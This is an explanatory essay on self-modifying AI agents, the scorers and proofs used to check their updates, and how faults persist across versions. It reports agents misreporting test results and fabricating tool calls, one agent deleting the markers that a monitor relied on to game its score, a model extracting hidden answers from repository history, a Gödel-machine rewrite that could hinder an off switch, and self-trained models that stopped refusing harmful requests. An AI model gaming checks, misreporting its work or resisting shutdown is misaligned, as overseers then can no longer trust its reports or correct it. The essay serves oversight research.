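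The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating new ones. The older systems test every new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

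Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and a limit of 800 tests.

| | Self-Improving Coding Agent (best score wins) | Darwin Gödel Machine (archive) | Huxley-Gödel Machine (clade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with descendants' best score, SWE-bench | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with descendants' best score, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
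| Final agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final agent on Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without that weighting, the clade rule's lead on SWE-bench shrinks, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41 for the alternatives. The difference between 56.7 and 53.3 per cent is two tasks out of 60, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The saving in processor time is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

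The paper also proves that a system that knew every clade's true potential could reproduce the decisions of the original, theoretical Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that the tests can be repeated under identical conditions. Under those assumptions, the scorer is right by definition. In practice, an agent may find a way to raise its score without doing the work. If its children inherit the trick, the whole clade looks productive and the rule directs more of the search to that clade.

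Researchers have kept changing the rules for scoring and selecting candidates. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also changes how candidates are proposed, by comparing several agents' attempts at the same task. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists two other variants. One combines agents from different branches, and the other, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, adds a reviewing agent that helps score the candidates and evolves along with the coding agent. Scores from early and late rounds may then come from different reviewers, which makes it harder for people to tell whether the programs have improved.

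### Why search magnifies scorer errors

Suppose that a search for a faster route script produces 1,000 candidates. Ten of them carry a fault that lifts their score above that of every sound candidate, such as a short cut through a doorway that people use. Safety tests catch each faulty script with probability 0.9 and never reject a sound one. The selection rule then installs the highest-scoring survivor. A faulty script wins unless the tests catch all ten, so the probability that one wins is

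$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

Choosing a survivor at random instead would produce a faulty script only about 0.1 per cent of the time, since on average one faulty script survives alongside 990 sound ones. With the same candidates and safety tests, choosing the highest-scoring survivor makes a faulty script about 650 times as likely.

It makes more sense for an inspector to read the top-ranked script first, because in most searches of this kind it is faulty. An inspector who instead reads 50 survivors drawn at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a faulty one, and may conclude that the tests work well.

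A larger search raises the risk of selecting a faulty script if the share of faulty scripts stays the same. If the test catches 90 per cent of faulty scripts, the risk is 10 per cent with one faulty script among 100 candidates and almost 100 per cent with 100 among 10,000. Better tests reduce the risk, but they have to be very good. With ten faulty scripts, the risk is 65 per cent, and the tests would need to catch each one with a probability of about 99.9 per cent to lower it to 1 per cent. Adding a second test that also catches 90 per cent would lower it to about 10 per cent, if its misses are independent of the first test's.

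These figures assume that the tests catch or miss each faulty script independently. If all ten scripts contained the same short cut, and the tests either caught it everywhere or missed it everywhere, the risk would be 10 per cent. Self-modifying agents are probably somewhere between these two cases, because related versions share code. The figures also assume that every faulty script outscores every sound one. If a fault raised the score only slightly, some sound scripts would still come out ahead. Selection makes faults that raise the score more likely to survive, but it helps to remove faults that lower it.

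### Scorers that failed

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own language model. When its context was very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had not run any tests.

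The researchers had the agents' code add markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model imitated a tool call in its text, it tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for these copies. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with the second point available only to agents that showed no sign of imitating tool calls. The agents could not see the checking program, and the researchers told them not to change the markers.

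Over 150 iterations, the search produced two notable agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without evading the check. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting text that described calls that never took place. A rule that selects the highest score would have chosen agent 114, which got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. But agent 114 had removed the markers that the checking program looked for in the log, so the model could go on inventing tool calls without being detected.

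The researchers found that agents gamed the score more often when they could read the checking program, so hiding it had helped somewhat. But agent 114 did not need to read the program to game the score, because some of the code used for measurement was in the part the agent was allowed to edit, and only an instruction protected it.

Candidates can also find answers that nobody meant to give them. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found such a leak while preparing experiments with deliberately contaminated benchmarks. For Polyglot-style tasks, Hyperagents gives the agent a copy of a code repository, reset to a point before the hidden tests and the reference solution were added. The repository's history still contained both, and in some preliminary runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched it with ordinary commands and recovered them.

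The Darwin Gödel Machine's test setup had the same leak. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the problem and agreed with the proposed fix of removing the history before the agent starts. The published Polyglot scores may still be sound, because Roesner and Kohno point out that the older models behind them may never have used the leak. The same setup can therefore give sound scores for one model and unsound scores for a more capable one.

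In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a model to diagnose a failed SWE-bench task and suggest an improvement, and they let it read the private tests for that task. They told it to suggest only general improvements. They also read logs and code changes and found no sign that any agent had built in answers to particular tests. The gains on other benchmarks support this finding, but the experiment relied on instructions and on people reading the code to guard against such answers.

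In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had introduced. It chose these tasks because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the benchmark's problems, and it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability.

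Those 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. An agent can pass them only by writing what the faulty test happens to require, which it may remember from training or guess. Such tasks affect the ranking more as scores rise, so they matter less in the Darwin Gödel Machine's range of 20 to 50 per cent. Memory from training is also a smaller problem there than in a comparison between models, because the first and last agents used the same model. However, a new scaffold could still raise the score by getting the model to recall more of what it saw in training.

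### Testing the remedies

Testing on held-out tasks is the most common protection against overfitting. Wang and colleagues ran a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. They then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark of 300 tasks, leaving out the 93 that the search had used. The starting agent solved 34.8 per cent of the remaining 207 tasks and the new agent solved 40.1 per cent. This gain of 5.3 points is about two-thirds of the 8.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

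The paper's title describes the result as "human-level coding agent development", but the held-out results are weak evidence for that claim. With the same language model, the best agent designed by people solved 39.6 per cent of the 207 tasks, one task fewer than the paper's agent. The paper's agent also beat the strongest system on the leaderboard by one task (48.8 against 48.3 per cent), but the two used different models. These results support a rough tie with human designers. Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-Bench-Live, a newer benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. Using another model, it solved 27.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 24.7 per cent for the previous leader.

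Held-out tasks protect against programs that have adapted too closely to particular tasks, but not against a fault in the measurement itself. Agent 114 would have earned a perfect score on any number of new tasks, because the checking program would have found no markers there either. New Polyglot tasks would also have leaked their answers if the researchers had prepared them in the same way. To find such faults, developers need to measure differently or have somebody read the winning program. Held-out tasks also become part of the selection if developers test fifty candidates on them and install the best. The developers then need a fresh set to find out how good the winner is.

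Even when the scorer has no faults, a candidate can win by luck, but correcting for the number of candidates works well against this problem. Suppose the incumbent solves half of all tasks, and each candidate attempts 50. A developer who tests one candidate and wants at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting one that is no better can require a score of 32 out of 50. If the developer instead tests 100 candidates, none better than the incumbent, the probability that at least one reaches 32 by luck is about 96 per cent, assuming the results are independent. The standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of candidates, which raises the required score to 37 out of 50.

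A candidate whose true success rate is 60 per cent will usually score below that mark, so a strict correction rejects real improvements unless the test is longer. With 500 tasks, a score of about 57 or 58 per cent would be enough. The correction also does not screen out the ten faulty scripts in the earlier example, because their high scores are not due to luck and would recur in a second trial.

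The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a milder safeguard against luck when it chooses its final agent. It ranks agents by a cautious estimate of their success rate, roughly the value that the true rate is 99 per cent likely to exceed. An agent that has passed three tests out of three gets an estimate of about 0.32, while one with 45 passes out of 60 gets about 0.6. The estimate accounts for how many tests an agent has taken, but not for how many agents were competing.

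### Protected cases

An update can also make the system better at one job and worse at another. Developers can guard against this with protected cases, which are jobs the system already does well and no update may make worse. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built protected cases into a program that surrounds an agent while it works. The agent may write new rules for its own instructions, but its model and code stay the same. It cannot edit the stored cases, the record of decisions, the scorer or the program that accepts or rejects its rules.

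The process starts when a language-model judge reports that the agent's work has stalled or got worse. The agent reads the report and writes a rule that should prevent the failure. The surrounding program then replays up to three earlier failures of that kind and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. It keeps the rule if two conditions hold:

1. On at least one of the failures, the measure that the rule is meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1.
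2. No measure on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

If a replay is impossible, the program monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure occurs less often. This evidence is much weaker because it involves no protected case. The rule also affects the agent's work during those sessions, even though it has not yet been accepted.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four language models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, for 16 comparisons. The tasks involved using apps, working at a command line, and serving airline and retail customers. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244 of them. The harness decided 803 cases by replay, accepting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed the failure that prompted them, and 211 had fixed it but damaged something that worked before.

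About 630 rules fixed the original failure, but a third of them did measurable harm elsewhere. Selection based only on the original failure would have accepted them all. The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because the harness replayed at most two protected cases for each rule and did not choose them for relevance.

It could also be lower, because the second condition checks for a fall in four measures on each of five cases, which makes 20 comparisons. If a harmless rule had an independent 2 per cent chance of an unlucky fall on each, the harness would reject about a third of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a second replay would give the same verdict. The judges also made mistakes. During development, they blamed the agent in 14 per cent of a sample of their explanations for consulting its own rules, which the harness required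 it to do. Better instructions for the judges reduced this to 0.17 per cent.

Agents with the harness completed more of their work in all 16 pairs, but the gains were small. The clearest gain was on 166 app tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Terra, where the average completion score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Only two pairs had a gain large enough to rule out chance at the usual 95 per cent level. The researchers did not test agents whose rules were accepted immediately, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the protected cases. The full setup cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

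With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the benefit on the app tasks turned into a loss as the number of rules grew. In the first quarter of the run, when the agent had 13 active rules on average, it scored 0.017 higher with the harness than without. By the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower. Each rule had passed its own test, but the rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. The harness retests the whole set of rules, but only on the failures it has stored, and it reacts only when the score on a single case falls by 0.05 or more. The loss was smaller than that and spread over many tasks, so the retest could not detect it.

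## What can be proved about a generated program

A test shows how a program behaved on the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input, so it would suit a system that writes programs faster than people can test them. In 1953, however, the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem stating that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has that property or none does.

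A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program outputs. For example, "never commands a speed above 2 metres per second" is a behavioural property, whereas "has fewer than 100 lines" describes the code, and anyone can check it by counting. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the warehouse robot's maker had a checker that could always tell whether a route script breaks the speed limit. The maker could take any program P and write a script that runs P without moving the robot, then commands 3 metres per second if P finishes. This script breaks the limit if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell, for any program, whether it finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

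The theorem rules out only a checker that answers every question and is always right. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is possible, and a maker can reject every script the checker cannot verify, though this also rejects some sound ones. People can also prove things about particular programs, as with the program that counts the robot's trips. Restricting the language can also make programs easier to check. For example, a script that reads ten on-off sensors and has no memory can receive only 1,024 different inputs, so a checker can go through them all. Similarly, Schmidhuber (2003) argues in *Gödel Machines* that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to machines that will experience only a limited number of events in their lifetime. But a finite number of cases can still be far too many to check, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable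 universe has atoms.

A system that writes its own programs also has an advantage over an inspector who must judge the programs they are given, because it can replace a program it cannot verify with a simpler one.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from which the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name, never rewrites itself without a proof. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a rewriting program and a proof. When it finds a proof that running the rewriting program now has higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine runs it. Utility is typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

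$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine at the present time $t$, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the time when the machine stops running. The expected value depends on $\mu$, a probability distribution over what the environment may do.

A machine that leaves its software as it is also keeps searching for rewrites, so the rule is stricter than "install anything better than the current program". Suppose a robot has 1,000 hours left and makes 60 deliveries an hour. A rewrite would raise this to 66 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite worth 80 deliveries an hour after ten hours, switching now yields 66,000 deliveries and waiting yields 79,800, so there is no valid proof in favour of switching. If the first rewrite keeps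 the searcher, switching now yields 79,860, and the machine should switch.

Schmidhuber derives what he calls global optimality from this comparison. If the machine's formal system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then any rewrite the machine installs is better than waiting for whatever its searcher might find later. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that a useless rewrite is worthwhile. The result also depends on the axioms, the statements the machine accepts without proof. The robot examples in the table are invented.

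| What the axioms describe | For the robot | If the description is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | A faulty memory chip may run a different program from the one in the proof |
| Initial software | The code of the problem solver and the proof searcher | After a technician patches the code by hand, the proof is about a program that no longer exists |
| Environment | How often people cross the aisle | The proof may fail in the busy weeks before Christmas |
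| Utility | One point per delivery, less the cost of electricity | A rewrite that saves time by passing close to people may be provably useful |

The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own code. The environment is harder to describe. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty about it, but someone still has to specify, as an axiom, which probability distributions are possible.

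Some useful rewrites have short proofs. A Gödel machine only has to prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility, so it may easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to install the change. Nobody has axioms from which to prove the kind of improvements that the Darwin Gödel Machine found. For example, its agents did better once they could view a file by line number, but this depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to its input. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would miss some good rewrites, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

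Finding a proof can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their probability, which falls with each added instruction. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of $10^{-20}$. The searcher may need about $10^{20}$ steps of its own to run one step of that program, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the search time has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but that result ignores constant factors such as this one. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher finds a proof that justifies the replacement.

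Requiring proof has two weaknesses as a way to keep control of the machine. First, a rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself, so later changes need proofs only if the new software still requires them. Second, Schmidhuber's utility formula rewards extending the machine's expected life. If the axioms describe an off switch, a rewrite that makes the switch harder to use might be provably useful, unless the people who wrote the utility function guarded against it.

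### Trusting a successor

A self-modifying system may build a successor that builds another in turn. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes this as an agent "tiling itself", like a repeating pattern. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied when such an agent can approve its successor, and found an obstacle in a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

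Suppose that program A performs an action only if a formal system T proves it safe. A must decide whether to install program B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster. A cannot check B's actions one by one beforehand, because B is meant to find actions that A would have missed. A therefore needs to prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

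Anyone who relies on T already believes this. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T also proves P itself. With $\Box P$ for "T proves P":

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

So if A could prove the general statement for every action, T would prove every action safe, including driving into the shelves.

The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that P is false therefore contradicts T, so T proves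 P.

The obstacle comes from approving a whole successor, B, in advance, and it arises even if everything B ever does has a valid proof. It does not come from safe actions that lack a proof, which a cautious designer might accept losing.

One response to this problem is to give each successor a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. In a simple version, an agent that starts with 50 levels can approve a chain of 50 successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

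Another approach is to limit what a successor may change. If system A proves that its successor B will always produce the same outputs as A, only sooner, then A doesn't need to trust B's judgement. Designers can also keep a fixed checker outside the chain of versions and require B to submit a proof for every action. This removes the need to trust B's reasoning in general, but it also prevents every version from adopting a better formal system.

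A third approach does not require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. These results concern idealised agents and do not yet provide a procedure for approving a real software update.

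None of the self-modifying agents in the experiments so far needed a proof to approve its successor, so Löb's theorem has not limited them. The theorem matters to anyone who hopes to replace repeated human approval with a single proof that covers all future versions.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described what he called proof-carrying code, a way to use proofs without trusting whoever produces them. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only its own part of the memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it complies. The recipient's software uses the program and the policy to work out a formula that, if true, guarantees compliance. A small checker then checks each step of the proof of that formula.

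Finding a proof may take days of search or great ingenuity, but checking one is routine. The producer can therefore be a language model that is often wrong, or even one that is trying to deceive. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula to be proved changes too. The recipient rejects the altered program unless the old proof still fits, in which case the program still complies with the policy. A digital signature shows who sent an update but not how the update behaves.

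The recipient still has to trust the checker, the software that works out the formula, and the hardware. These can stay the same while the generator changes with every version, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own checker. The recipient also has to write a policy precise enough to express as a formula, which is much easier for memory access than for most of what people want from a robot.

### A speed limit for any script

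The robot's maker can guarantee the speed limit without analysing the script at all, by placing a wrapper between the script and the motors. The script outputs a number $y$, and the wrapper sends the motors

$$v=\min(\max(0,y),\,2)$$

in metres per second. Whatever $y$ is, $\max(0,y)$ is at least 0. The smaller of that number and 2 is at most 2, and it is at least 0 because both numbers are. So $0\leq v\leq 2$. The proof says nothing about how the script arrived at $y$, so it also covers scripts that nobody has written yet. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because every wrapped script obeys the limit, which makes the property trivial in the theorem's sense.

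The proof applies to the real robot only if the script can't edit the wrapper or reach the motors without going through it, and only if the motors obey the command, even on a ramp. The proof also assumes that $y$ is a real number, but on a computer it can be "not a number", a special value for results such as zero divided by zero. In Python, `max(0, y)` turns that value into 0, but `max(y, 0)` returns it unchanged, so two wrappers that are equivalent for real numbers can behave differently.

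Even when all these conditions hold, the robot can run into a pedestrian. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second, it travels 1 metre before it starts to brake and another 2 metres before it stops. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the robot hits them at about 1.7 metres per second, even though every command it received was within the limit.

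A better wrapper could use the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle, in metres, and allow only speeds for which

$$0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2}\leq d$$

At 1.5 metres, the limit would be 1.3 metres per second. The maker could prove that the robot stops in time, provided the sensor never overestimates the distance, the floor gives enough grip and the obstacle stays still. A person who steps out from behind a shelf violates the last condition, because the distance falls instantly from perhaps ten metres to 1.5. If the robot has to recognise people with a camera, the maker cannot prove that it will see them, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels to use as a specification.

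### Contracts for language models

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies wrappers to agents that contain language models. A planner, itself a language model, writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program can call a model only through a wrapper with a contract, which states what must be true of the call's input and output.

The wrapper lets the model try up to five times and tests each answer against the contract. After a failure, it sends the model the conditions that the answer broke. If all five attempts fail, the wrapper uses a fallback program that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract. In one example, the answer must be a number between two bounds, and the fallback moves an answer outside them to the nearest bound, as the robot's wrapper does.

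The verifier then uses these contracts to prove that the whole agent meets its specification:

$$\forall x:\ \Phi(x)\Rightarrow\Psi(x,f(x))$$

Developers can prove that for every input $x$ that satisfies condition $\Phi$, the agent's output $f(x)$ satisfies condition $\Psi$. The proof holds whatever weights the model has, so they can train the model further without repeating the proof.

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on several kinds of work. In program verification, the agent had to add hints to a Dafny program so that the verifier could prove it correct, without changing the program itself. In customer service, the agent had to follow the company's rules in every action, such as those on who may receive a refund. In mathematics, the agent had to turn a word problem into a formula that follows a given grammar. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, followed in brackets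 by the share that broke the specification.

| Task | Language model alone | Best earlier system | SEVerA without the specification | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program verification, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| Program verification, DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
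| Customer service, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| Mathematical formulas | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not reported | 66.0% (0%) |

The zeros in the last column are expected from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The gains in completion rate are more surprising, because a strict rule might make an agent less useful. Banerjee and colleagues attribute them to the planner, which can no longer succeed with programs that take short cuts. On HumanEvalDafny, 88.9 per cent of outputs from the version without the specification passed the verifier, but only 84.8 per cent both passed and left the original program unchanged. The other outputs that passed had altered the problem instead of solving it.

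Some of the samples are small. The airline test had 38 conversations, going by the sizes that Banerjee and colleagues give, so the lead of 13 percentage points over the best earlier system amounts to five conversations. The fallback supplied the final output in 21.6 per cent of the airline cases and 2.1 per cent of the mathematical ones. It keeps the agent within the rules, but on its own it completed only 5.4 per cent of the airline tasks and none of the mathematical ones.

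In another test, SEVerA had to recover formulas from noisy data while respecting known bounds. It found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. PySR, an established method based on genetic programming, returned a formula that broke the bounds in about 63 per cent of cases.

People wrote the specification for each task, while the planner wrote the contracts for individual model calls. This division is reasonable because a poor contract can reduce performance but cannot make the verifier accept a program that violates the specification. People also supplied the rule checker for customer service and the axioms about library functions. SEVerA accepts both without proof, so an error in either can undermine any proof that relies on it. According to one axiom in the paper, raising any real number up to 1 to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is false for $-2$, whose square is 4. The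 mistake probably did no harm, because the task used only numbers from 0 upwards, but the verifier could not have detected it.

The experiments ran on Python code that Dafny's translator produced from the verified programs, and the guarantee assumes that the translation is correct. The guarantee also doesn't limit time or the number of model calls, and it doesn't cover whether the customer got what they needed. In the airline test, SEVerA broke no rules but left nearly half of the requests unresolved.

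### Tools that cannot exceed an agent's permissions

SEVerA proves properties of an agent's outputs. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) aim instead to limit what an agent can reach, however many tools it writes for itself. L3M is a scaffold written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and agents write their new tools in Lean too.

L3M represents permissions as capability tokens, which are values in the program that only one module can create. Each token records its limits, such as which folders an agent may change or which websites it may contact. A person grants the permissions, and L3M creates the matching tokens when the agent starts. Every file or network operation requires a token, so a tool without the right one does not compile. Text that the model reads, including an instruction planted by an attacker, may change the model's requests but does not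 create tokens.

Suppose that an agent keeps searching a folder for unfinished work, one file at a time. It can write a tool that does the whole search. Before offering the tool to the agent, L3M makes these checks:

1. The source must be a single expression without unsafe features, new axioms or any attempt to create a token.
2. The tool's type must list every kind of access that the tool uses. If the tool contacts a website without declaring network access, it fails the check.
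3. The agent's existing tokens must cover everything on the list.

A person can tell what a tool may access from its type, without reading the rest of the code. This resembles proof-carrying code, with the type as the claim and Lean as the checker. The agent gains new abilities without widening its permissions. L3M also refuses any request to give a new agent wider permissions than the agent that starts it has.

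The proofs cover only part of these guarantees. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a tool that passes the check directly names only approved components. They argue that the checks together are enough to contain a deliberately malicious tool, and they test this, but they do not prove it. The guarantees also rely on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and several small pieces of C code.

A formal statement can also be false in its most natural form. Eisenach and colleagues had to amend one such statement before they could prove it. The original version said that every agent's permissions lie within those recorded for the agent at the top of its tree. They found a counterexample one level down, because a new agent also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's recorded permissions do not list.

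An experiment measured how much these limits hinder agents on 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The agents all used the model Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell | 41.7% |
| L3M with only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% |
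| The same, without tools written by the agent | 24.3% |

In the last two rows, either L3M could undo each action or a token had limited it in advance, so the agent needed no approval for individual steps. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that under these limits an agent can do about two-thirds of what it can do with the shell. Counting successful attempts instead of tasks, the share is closer to half, with 18 successes against 34. The tools the agents wrote for themselves account for only one additional task out of 37, so the experiment provides little evidence yet that writing such tools is useful. The gap between L3M and Claude Code has several possible causes, including that nobody had tuned L3M for such tasks and that its shell had no network access.

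In L3M, the specification consists of theorems about permissions, which the developers wrote, and the permissions themselves, which the user chooses to grant. If the user lets one agent read private source code and contact any website, the agent can leak the code without violating any theorem. An agent that may read a password and publish files can likewise publish the password. The theorems also do not cover whether an agent had a good reason for an action, or whether the code it writes is correct.

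Agents can also work on L3M's own source code. A change that breaks a proved property does not compile, but an agent can get around this by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. The weaker version then passes every check. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specification and evaluation criteria, under separate permissions, and judge every candidate, including the assumptions in its proofs, against them.

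## How unwanted changes arise and persist across versions

A fault in a self-modifying system can persist after people have removed its original cause, because the faulty version helps write its successor. The faulty version may also set the practice tasks and produce the logs that people use to judge that successor. In an ordinary program, such as a warehouse robot's route script, a programmer can correct the faulty line and the next version starts without it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, observes that self-evolving agents break an assumption behind most theoretical guarantees for machine learning, because they produce their own data, evaluator and components.

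### Thompson's compiler

The best-known example involves no AI. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a compiler can pass a fault to the next compiler with no sign of it in the source code. A compiler translates source code, which people read, into an executable, which the machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version translated the source code of the next.

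Thompson changed the compiler in two ways. Whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a password that he knew. Whenever it translated its own source code, it added both changes to the new compiler. He installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. Anyone who used it to rebuild the compiler from the clean source got both changes again.

Compilers pass on harmless information in the same way. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add `\v` to the language, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source code. Once that compiler is installed, the programmer can replace the number in the source with `\v`, because the compiler already translates it correctly. After that, the number exists only in the executable, and each compiler inserts it into the next version it compiles.

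*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports a new trial of Thompson's original 1975 code, which consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes. When the altered compiler translated the same clean source code, the resulting compiler was 12,918 bytes, and the login program it built accepted the secret password.

In the 1970s another group at Bell Labs copied Thompson's altered compiler without knowing what it contained. A small bug in his code added one byte to a string inside the compiler each time the compiler compiled itself. Because Unix rounded the size of executables up to an even number of bytes, the compiler grew by two bytes every second time. Reading the source code would not have revealed the alteration, but the group noticed from the growth that something was wrong and eventually got back to a clean compiler.

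*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a more systematic check. An independent second compiler compiles the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, which is the compiler that produced the suspect executable. The resulting program then compiles the suspect compiler's source code. If the output matches the suspect executable bit for bit, the source code accurately describes the executable. To escape detection, an attacker would have to subvert the second compiler too, and the defender can choose that compiler after the attack.

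The check requires the parent compiler to give the same output whenever it translates the same input. A match means only that people can rely on reading the source code, not that the source code is harmless. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a Microsoft compiler was quietly inserting calls into the programs it built to report usage data. The check would not normally detect this.

The developers of the programming language Go build each compiler with an earlier release. Anyone can start from version 1.4, which is written in C, and rebuild the whole chain.

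Neither method works directly for an agent whose next version comes from a language model, because the same request may produce different code each time, so two rebuilds may differ even if nobody tampered with either. However, people can read the code and instructions that make up an agent's scaffold, so a fault there is visible in the version now running. Model weights are more like Thompson's executable, since nobody can find a fault by reading them.

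### Harmful changes without an attacker

Thompson planted his fault deliberately, but harmful changes can also arise while an agent improves itself in the usual way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it takes to produce an answer).

Researchers tested models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from practice tasks it makes up. In one such system, Absolute-Zero, the model sets itself coding problems and solves them. Every model they tested from this system, and one from a similar system for planning tasks, gave fewer safe answers after self-training, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. They also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps, and found a gradual decline in safety.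 After self-training, a third system, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

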